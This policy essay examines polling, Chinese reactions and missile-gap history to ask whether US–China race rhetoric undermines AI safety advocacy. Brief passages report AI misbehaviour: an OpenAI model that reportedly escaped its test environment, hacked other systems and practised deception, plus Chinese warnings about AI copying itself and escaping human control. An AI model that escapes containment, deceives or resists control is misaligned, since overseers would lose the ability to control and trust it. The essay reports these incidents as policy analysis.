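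Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that Gallup found a shift of the same size on weapons. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, 39% of Americans were in favor and 48% were against. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% were in favor and 32% were against. Axios reported this under the headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), although the question was about other countries in general.

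Neither poll contradicts the 2018 experiment. Gallup's respondents had to imagine that a rival already had the weapon, which changes the situation and not just the rhetoric. America's New Majority Project first asked its question without mentioning a rival, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's control group was told of one from the start. Together, the results suggest that mentioning a competitor moves some people toward speed, but that then urging them to beat it sways hardly anyone. That would put more of the responsibility on whoever mentions China first. But this is only a guess, because the comparison is across different years, questions and pollsters.

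### Why the polls seem to disagree

In October 2025 RAND reported that most Americans see leadership in AI as crucial. Six months later the polling firm Change Research reported that voters wanted safety even if it meant falling behind China. Both findings can be true because the two organizations asked different kinds of question. RAND asked a *rating question*, which measures how much people value one thing, such as an American lead. Change Research asked a *trade-off question*, in which people have to give up some of one thing to get more of another.

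RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey in which respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. The survey found that 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority." The ratings can't support that conclusion because respondents didn't have to rank AI leadership above anything else, and could have given clean water and good schools a 10 as well.

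Polls that ask people to rate how important it is for the US to lead in AI mostly agree, but their headline figures differ because pollsters group the answers differently. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of respondents said it is extremely or very important for the US to lead, and another 34% called it somewhat important. The total of 77% is close to the 79% Gallup got when it asked whether it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

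*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that in the same Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Since 79% wanted to be ahead, at least 59% must want to be ahead and also accept a slower pace for the sake of rules. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents similarly wanted both weapons and cooperation.

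Change Research, unlike Gallup, mentioned China in its trade-off question. Swartz writes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead in AI to China, and that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it on those terms. He gives no exact percentages, so the majority could be slim. A year earlier, the firm asked a similar question about making American companies less competitive globally and got a similar answer. In that earlier survey, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

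| Poll | Date and sample | Who ran or paid for it | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | RAND, partly from donations | Rating |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Published 2025, national sample of adults | Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Both |
| Change Research (Swartz) | March 2025, 2,299 voters; April 2026, 2,702 voters | Change Research | Both in 2025; trade-off in 2026 |
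| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | Pew | Rating |

Small changes in the wording of a trade-off question can greatly affect the answers. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, polled 1,040 Americans and gave the results to TIME. Three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the pollsters described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so a voter who was afraid of China could choose it too. The result may reflect the appeal of security framing more than a willingness to lose a race.

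In the same poll, half of voters supported something close to a leadership claim, that the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Only 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. That is encouraging for people like Leopold Aschenbrenner who want to use a lead to work on safety, although probably few of those voters have thought about how one country would stop all the others.

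Two years later, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, also commissioned a poll. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports that guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America must lead China in technology. But this compares support for separate opinions, so it doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

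Groups that want regulation paid for several of these polls, but others with different interests got similar results. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was Eric Schmidt's successor to the national security commission he chaired, and it wants America to win. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 80% said AI rules should put protecting the public first and 19% said promoting innovation. Among Republicans, 77% chose protecting the public.

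Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that depends less on a single choice of words. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them American, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, put government or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage over those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. None of the features was about beating another country, so the study doesn't show whether people would still prefer safety if they heard an argument about China.

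A University of Maryland survey (CISSM, 2025) came closer to a real debate. Majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still backed all five proposed AI rules in the survey. So if a focus group agrees with an argument about competition, a lobbyist shouldn't assume that the argument has won their support.

The main weakness of all the trade-off questions is that respondents face no consequences for their answers. Another is that many voters who agreed to risk the American lead may not have thought there was one. Pew found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12% think the US is, with the rest calling it even or unsure. Scott Alexander argues that the US has ten times China's computing power and can adopt a few safety rules without losing its lead. That argument would be new to most of these voters. It might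 make them more relaxed about rules, or it might make them want to protect the lead.

### Talks with Beijing

In 2026, while the White House was considering an order on AI oversight, Americans for Responsible Innovation polled Republican voters. Rocco reports in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* that 77% liked the idea of Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China. The Fox poll's results seem to show the opposite. Voters split 51% to 49% on whether the US should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, and six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act alone.

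The most likely explanation is the mention of Trump. Republicans who distrust international coordination may trust their own president to get a good deal, and "negotiating" sounds tougher than "coordinating". If so, Republican voters are more likely to support an agreement with China when Trump proposes it than when a safety group does. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents, who weren't told any president's position, showed no clear preference between national and international rules.

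Distrust of China doesn't necessarily turn people against an agreement either. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI risk. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. An advocate could answer their worry by proposing a treaty with inspections, without promising to beat China.

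The focus groups also hint at what does persuade conservatives. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Engagious replaced the warnings with this story, and people who had dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering now found it plausible. Focus groups are too small to give percentages, and the second script differed in other ways too, but the finding fits the White House's change of mind after Mythos.

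Some experiments have tested whether talk of a US-China crisis changes how hopeful people are about cooperation. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a LessWrong chat channel gave somewhat higher odds of cooperation if they had first imagined deciding whether to attack China over an AI breakthrough. Two similar studies, with 39 and 40 people, found no significant effect. These results don't settle the question, because with about 20 people in each group only a very large effect would stand out from chance, and readers of an AI risk forum are not typical voters.

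### Security language and climate change

Climate campaigners tried security language before AI safety advocates did, also hoping to reach conservatives. In December 2010, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three articles about climate change, which stressed the environment, public health or national security. The articles had the same structure and were each about 610 words long. Readers then clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry.

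Overall, the health article produced the most hope, and the security article produced the least hope and the most anger. The researchers had sorted people beforehand into six groups, from those most alarmed about climate change to those who dismissed it. Anger at the security article was strongest in the two most skeptical groups, which leaned conservative and which campaigners had hoped to win over. One of the two sentences these groups disliked most reported a Pentagon review that called global warming a key national security issue.

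The researchers weren't sure why. These readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cared about to win their support for a cause they rejected. Howard Lutnick voiced a similar suspicion about security arguments for AI rules, and Anton Leicht expects Congress to share it.

The result may not apply directly to AI safety. Readers can click on a sentence that irritates them without opposing the policy, and another climate study found that security framing can affect support for clean energy. The angry readers already doubted that the problem was real, whereas Gallup found that 79% of Republicans favored keeping AI safety rules. The article also didn't mention a foreign rival, so the experiment is evidence about security framing but not about arguments for denying China chips or beating it.

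Researchers who later tested a security frame alongside a message denying climate change pointed out that earlier climate experiments had left out opposing messages, and so had probably overestimated a frame's effect. Nearly every AI poll leaves them out too, although a voter who hears that testing will help America stay ahead of China will soon hear from someone else that it will give China the lead.

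### Officials

The dispute is mainly about the people who write export controls and decide whether a lab must delay a model, rather than voters. There is one real experiment on such policymakers, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes it. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to send about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some got a story about either growing competition between the US and China or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others got expert information, and a control group got basic facts about the think tank. All the emails invited the legislators to a webinar.

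Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. The economic and geopolitical messages drew no more interest than the social and ethical ones, in either party. This is weak evidence against the belief that politicians pay attention only to competition. Schiff and Schiff measured clicks on links, webinar registrations and attendance, which show curiosity rather than agreement. According to the abstract of their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the think tank's emails went to legislative offices, so aides may have clicked some of the links. The emails also went out in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and to state legislators, who had no say over chip exports.

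National security practitioners are closer to the decisions, and *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 of them about AI's risks and benefits. They leaned toward caution when weighing speed against safety, and a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they personally found acceptable. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and people who already worry about AI may have been more willing to fill it in. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that security professionals want only to go faster.

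If such people think this, persuading them may not be the main difficulty. According to the report's foreword, the community has reached the right verdict but its institutions have failed to act on it. An official can privately think the risk is too high and still press ahead because he expects China to, as cautious players do in the race models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about opinions but didn't test messages, so their results don't show whether talk of China makes such an official more or less likely to hold back.

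Polls of voters are a poor guide to how members of Congress and their aides would react. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did, and most members of Congress and their aides fit that description. Officials also know things voters don't, so an aide who has read an estimate of America's lead in computing power won't react to a claim about Chinese progress the way a voter who thinks China is already ahead would.

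Even with voters, nobody has run the experiment that would help most to resolve the dispute. Existing polls mostly test the argument that regulation will let China win, and voters mostly resist it. Critics of safety advocates are worried about a different message, that regulation will help America win. To test that message, researchers could argue for safety tests to one group by citing terrorism and to another by citing the need to stay ahead of China, then ask both groups about the tests and about a delay or a treaty. If the second group supported the tests more but the delay less, that would be evidence for the critics' view.

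Schiff and Schiff's method would suit congressional offices, where thousands of aides read briefings as part of their job. Until someone tries it there, claims about what persuades officials will depend on lobbyists' impressions of their own meetings.

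## How the language is received in China

No one has run an experiment to test how Chinese officials respond to American messages. The evidence comes from Chinese plans and budgets, visitors' conversations in Beijing and Shanghai, and the order of events. It bears on the critics' third link, the claim that American talk of beating China makes Beijing race harder and cooperate less, though either effect could occur without the other.

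### What Chinese plans ask for

Chinese officials described AI as a competition before most American politicians did. In the 2017 plan that alarmed Washington, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, quotes the same phrase from the AI+ initiative, Beijing's blueprint for using AI throughout the economy. Beijing issued the initiative in summer 2025, shortly after Trump's AI Action Plan, but the phrase was already eight years old and so did not originate as a response to that plan. Werbach also quotes Xi telling the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI.

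A country can seek an advantage in AI without seeking AGI. According to Transformer, China's AI+ initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, officials did promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." But the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even this cautious promise may refer to something less ambitious than what people in San Francisco call AGI. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and no country won a race for those technologies.

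Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party still asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state bent on AGI would probably have to do. Spending also suggests that China is not bent on AGI. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That leaves out large companies such as Alibaba, which can pay for research from their profits. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI instead.

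Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gives another reason for the difference. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on computing power. Her explanation complicates the case that China isn't racing. If Chinese labs hold back because they can't get chips, their spending is weak evidence of what they would do with more of them. Supporters of export controls can cite their restraint as a sign that the controls work.

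### Signs of a race

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That is only partly comforting, because a company could build a self-improving system without thinking much about where it would lead.

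Chinese writers use the language of racing too. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and the international order, Zhou (2026) describes an escalating race between models and says China keeps narrowing the gap with the United States. One of Zhou's examples is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that ranked fourth of 189 in a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the three companies Zhou praises, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including Americans. A government that expected the first AGI to bring permanent dominance would have a strong reason to stop them. Beijing may care more about getting the world to use Chinese models, which is similar to what David Sacks wants for American ones.

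American officials have accused Chinese companies of catching up unfairly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China called American accusations of AI theft "groundless", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly responded differently in talks that July, defending distillation as a standard technique.

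Chinese companies' use of distillation shows that they want to catch up quickly and cheaply. It can't get them to superintelligence first, because someone else has to build the stronger model first. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that one US official called distillation Washington's main explanation for how China is closing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, and slower American progress would slow China too.

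Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and most of this evidence fits that view. This could change, since Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than they were when Beijing wrote the AI+ initiative.

### What people heard in China

Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that at one meeting a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", and said it made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

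This is the most specific account anyone has given of how race talk might do harm in China, and the mechanism is plausible. American opponents of regulation ask whether China would accept the same rules, and their Chinese counterparts can ask the same about the United States. But the account rests on a remark by one unnamed person, which a critic of the race narrative passed on to a journalist who was writing against that narrative. A Chinese guest at an international conference may also find it easier to blame Washington than Beijing for weak Chinese safeguards. And the remark was about a White House document, so it is not direct evidence about safety advocates.

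Later events don't fit the account very well. The Straits Times describes a Chinese AI safety framework from September 2024, which says it can't be ruled out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, regulators released an expanded version that describes a sudden "leap" in an AI's intelligence and adds the principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

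Chinese safety researchers also kept their access to state media. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng), a published conversation about why the world is worried about superintelligence, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says the central dangers are failed alignment and loss of control. The participant in Shanghai may still be right, because the rules might have been stricter if the Action Plan had opened differently, but advocates of guardrails evidently had an audience.

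Benjamin Todd, a writer associated with effective altruism, spent two weeks in China and described his conversations there in *Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire*. He asked people what might make China take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know, but one suggestion was that a prominent AI project led by the US government would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for such a project, like the one from the US-China commission, could easily defeat their own purpose, and that anyone who wanted to keep the American lead would do better to stay quiet.

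Todd's conclusion depends on someone's guess in answer to a hypothetical question. In that guess, language is also secondary, because a huge government project would be what got China's attention and a slogan about dominance would make things worse.

In Beijing in 2024, however, Steve Hsu found "quiet confidence" among scientists, investors and business people that nothing the United States did would stop China's rise, and a sense that China would manage to train its AI despite the chip war. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, an online discussion, includes Hsu's own words. Gwern had passed on Hsu's impressions as a sign that nobody in China was interested in an AI arms race, which is a rather different claim. People with this confidence may still want to compete, but they have less reason to panic when an American senator talks about winning.

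*Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives the fullest Chinese argument that the language itself is harmful. Xiao thinks the idea of a race makes officials put speed first and share less information about risks. Xiao is perhaps most concerned that it deepens mistrust and encourages officials to see even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive, which is the security dilemma again. Mistrust also makes accidents more dangerous, because if an AI system malfunctions, the other side may take the failure for an attack and have very little time to check.

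Xiao's essay gives no example of a Chinese official changing a decision because of something an American said. Xiao's center also runs a long-standing AI dialogue with Brookings and suggests more such exchanges as the remedy, so the argument comes from someone with a professional interest in cooperation, though that doesn't make it wrong. Su and Jia (2025) make a narrower complaint in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a paper on the dangers of comparing AI with nuclear technology. They think a Cold War picture of US-China competition oversimplifies the world and leaves out other countries.

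Surveys of Chinese opinion are scarce. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. About 61% disagreed with the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. Only 17% worried that AI might threaten the human race, and more opposed a six-month worldwide pause than supported one, by 43% to 35%. But 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

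Students at two elite universities don't represent the whole country, though many of them will have influential jobs. They gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, and Corvino and Li warn that some may have given answers meant to please the government, which favors both regulation and cooperation. The survey included no American rhetoric, so we can't tell whether hearing that America must win would have made the students less willing to cooperate.

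### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing adds that no country can handle such risks alone.

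According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Party members generally treat what appears in *Qiushi* as a political guideline, according to Table.Media's *Intelligence chief outlines threat landscape* (2026), but some readers may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The editors were at least comfortable with the passage, because they republished it on the journal's website eleven days later as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

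Qing also explains why cooperation has gone badly, and the explanation supports the critics. Qing writes that "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, have treated too much of AI as a security matter, used it as a political tool, imposed several rounds of export controls and formed exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. In Qing's account, this keeps reducing trust between the major powers and stops them from making progress on controlling military AI, sharing open-source work or assessing risks together. The editors reprinted this passage as well, in Qiushi's *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026).

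Qing raises the possibility of human extinction but proposes a modest remedy. Because rival blocs make a full agreement unlikely soon, Qing wants countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Distrust may already have done harm by making loss of control a lower priority.

But Beijing wants the export controls lifted, so Chinese writers have a motive to say that the controls harm safety. Some of the wording is also stock language. Qing calls on countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one's own security above others'. The same sentence appears word for word in Zhong (2026), a July article on *Qiushi*'s website titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*. Zhong partly blamed America's lack of attention to safety for an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into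 Hugging Face. American deregulation evidently gives Chinese writers a chance to present China as the responsible power, which is nearly the opposite of the reaction the critics fear.

### Telling words from deeds

Qing mentions geopolitical "narratives", but the specific complaints are about export controls and diplomatic clubs. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also focuses on concrete threats. In an April article in *Qiushi*, summarized by the research firm Trivium China (2026), he lists the great powers' technology contest as one of six kinds of threat. His evidence is the use of AI to find targets and support combat decisions in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. In September he wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. A security minister would worry about that danger even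 if American officials never described AI as a race.

Public complaints are an imperfect guide, since an official might resent a slogan but find it more dignified to complain about chips. Timing offers another way to test whether the language matters, because American rhetoric and actions haven't always matched. From January 2025 the White House talked more openly about dominance than its predecessor had, but that summer it let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China. In October 2025, three months after the Action Plan, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce. If hostile language had been the main influence on relations, relations should have got worse.

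The Five-Year Plan is a test of the other prediction, that China would race harder. Chinese officials finished it after more than a year of American talk about dominance, but they wrote only of exploring paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A critic could answer that even this goes further than the AI+ initiative, which didn't mention AGI a few months earlier. But one cautious line is slight evidence of a new race, and Chinese companies' own progress could explain it just as well.

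Export controls have probably had more effect than any speech. They limit what Chinese labs can build, as Ng points out, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which is why Sacks opposed them. The Chinese government had wanted its own chip industry for years before the 2022 controls, so not all of its later investment in chips is a reaction to them.

Chinese coverage in September 2026 allows a rough comparison of how different kinds of statement are received. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning very intelligent AI. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), an article on the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha, retold his argument at length and with sympathy. On 8 September, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within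 the decade. David Cowhig's translation in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) shows that *Global Times*, a state newspaper known for its hostility to Washington, passed on the warning without attacking the researchers.

*Global Times* denounced Amodei's call for a slower pace, published the same month, as a "Cold War" tactic. The commerce ministry cited his essay as proof of American ambitions. Amodei runs the company where the three researchers work and shares their fear of losing control, but he also asked Washington to keep chips from China and wanted democracies to stay ahead.

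Other differences may also explain the hostile reaction to Amodei. He is a chief executive promoting a policy, and a newspaper may report a prediction neutrally but attack a proposal. The reaction may also have been to the chip ban he wanted rather than to how he described it. Even so, the comparison suggests that Chinese commentators can distinguish a warning about AI from a plan to hold China back. An advocate who talks about loss of control has much less reason to worry about Beijing's reaction than one who makes a denial or leadership claim. The reaction to Amodei also seems to have been only verbal, as nobody has pointed to a Chinese budget or research program that changed because of his essay.

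### Talks that went ahead

Researchers from the two countries kept meeting even when the rhetoric was at its worst. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, counts twelve rounds of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua since 2019. The participants have produced a shared glossary of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought leading American, Chinese and other scientists together five times since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in 2024, they agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval. They met in Shanghai in the month the White House published its Action Plan.

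Scientists from both sides have also published together. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Their coauthors included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

Li thinks these contacts lasted because private foundations pay for most of them, so they didn't need a president's support. Their distance from government also limits what can be concluded from them. The Americans who attend rarely brief Congress, and Li finds their work has little effect on American policy. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Western colleagues wonder whether they speak for themselves.

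Li warned that there might be no official framework for cooperation while Trump was president. But when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS saw no major breakthroughs, and analysts it cited valued the meeting mostly for creating working groups.

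The November summit in Shenzhen was a harder test, because Washington had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so it is unclear how much they settled. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs could still strain the improved relations.

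At that summit, Trump was the more reluctant of the two. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. A year earlier, Trump's science adviser had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Xi gave up little by making his offers, and China might balk at inspections if Washington ever proposed them. Still, Beijing kept asking for talks in 2026, whereas the critics' third link has China withdrawing when it hears American hostility.

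This counts against the strong claim that race talk provokes China into racing or makes cooperation impossible. A weaker claim could still be true. The two governments might have begun assessing risks together by now if Washington had been less hostile, as Qing implies. Even then, the chip controls would probably be more to blame than the slogans. A channel for reporting incidents is useful to two governments that distrust each other, but a limit on how fast companies may improve their models would require far more trust, and the two leaders announced no such limit in September or November.

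## What Cold War arms control suggests

Rival governments have accepted demanding limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually inspected each other's bases and destroyed thousands of missiles, even though American politicians had spent decades winning votes by warning that the Soviets were ahead. Both sides of the AI dispute cite this history, though usually different parts of it.

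### The missile gap

After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies had to predict how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The agencies could track test flights but knew almost nothing about production. In a note he dictated in 1961, Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, said he would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the weapon was too important to leave out. An internal review from 1968, which the CIA (1970) later placed in its historical files, records how the agencies lowered their predictions.

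| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |
| True number | 4 | 1961 |

The true number comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan, speaking on a panel recorded in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The United States never had fewer of these missiles in service than the Soviets, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The American advantage was enormous if bombers are included. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the United States had about 6,000 warheads and the Soviets had 300.

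Until 1960 the estimates covered what the Soviets could build, but the public read them as predictions of what the Soviets would build. Analysts also assumed that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. Kaplan says the analysts had earlier expected 500 Soviet bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories couldn't be producing that many, people concluded that the Soviets must be building missiles instead, and kept the figure of 500. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He knew he was behind and feared the Americans would take advantage.

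The Air Force, which stood to get the new American missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates. Kennedy told the Senate that "we are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", as quoted in Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Eisenhower's administration had spy-plane photographs that suggested otherwise, but couldn't cite them without revealing what its spies could see, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that Kennedy was not informed until he became president. Kennedy later joked on a secret White House tape that he had helped spread the myth.

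The missile gap alarm was false and useful to the people who raised it, but it is harder to say whether it caused the build-up that followed. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. By February 1961, when the gap began to look doubtful, the United States already planned to build a fleet of missile submarines and 500 Minutemen, a new missile that crews could launch quickly. McNamara eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen. There were other reasons to build them. Sputnik had shown that Soviet rockets worked, and the United States wanted a force that could survive a first strike however many missiles the Soviets had. The head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minutemen to aim at every threatening military target in the Soviet Union. The CIA's review concludes that its estimates contributed to the scare but "did not cause it", although the agency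 was judging its own mistake.

The best evidence against the missile-gap rhetoric is that the planned missile force grew after officials knew there was no gap. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam describes Kennedy asking McNamara why he wanted 950 missiles when White House advisers thought far fewer would do. McNamara agreed with the advisers but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The story is secondhand, but if it is true, years of alarm had made it politically too risky to ask for fewer missiles, even though McNamara himself thought fewer were enough. Reeves reports in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that by late 1961 Kennedy's public argument had also changed, and he was promising to do whatever it took "to protect our lead." I think the rhetoric probably made an existing build-up larger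 and harder to stop.

The Soviets did respond, but mostly to things other than Kennedy's campaign speeches. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy described how far ahead the United States was, in a speech to businessmen in Virginia that was really meant for Khrushchev. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for the imbalance. In an estimate that the U.S. State Department has since published, American analysts expected the Soviets to have 205–235 launchers by mid-1964, and by the early 1970s the Soviets had more than the United States. In June 1967 McNamara said, "What an insane road we are both following" (National Security Archive, 2021). In a speech that September he admitted that the United States had built more than it needed and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to American missiles. Nobody has shown that Kennedy's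 speeches had a similar effect.

A more basic problem with using the missile gap against safety advocates is that Kennedy and the Air Force warned about a rival because they wanted more missiles, which they got, while safety advocates do so to get safeguards. Safety advocates are more like the officials who promised military strength in order to get a treaty.

### Treaties sold as strength

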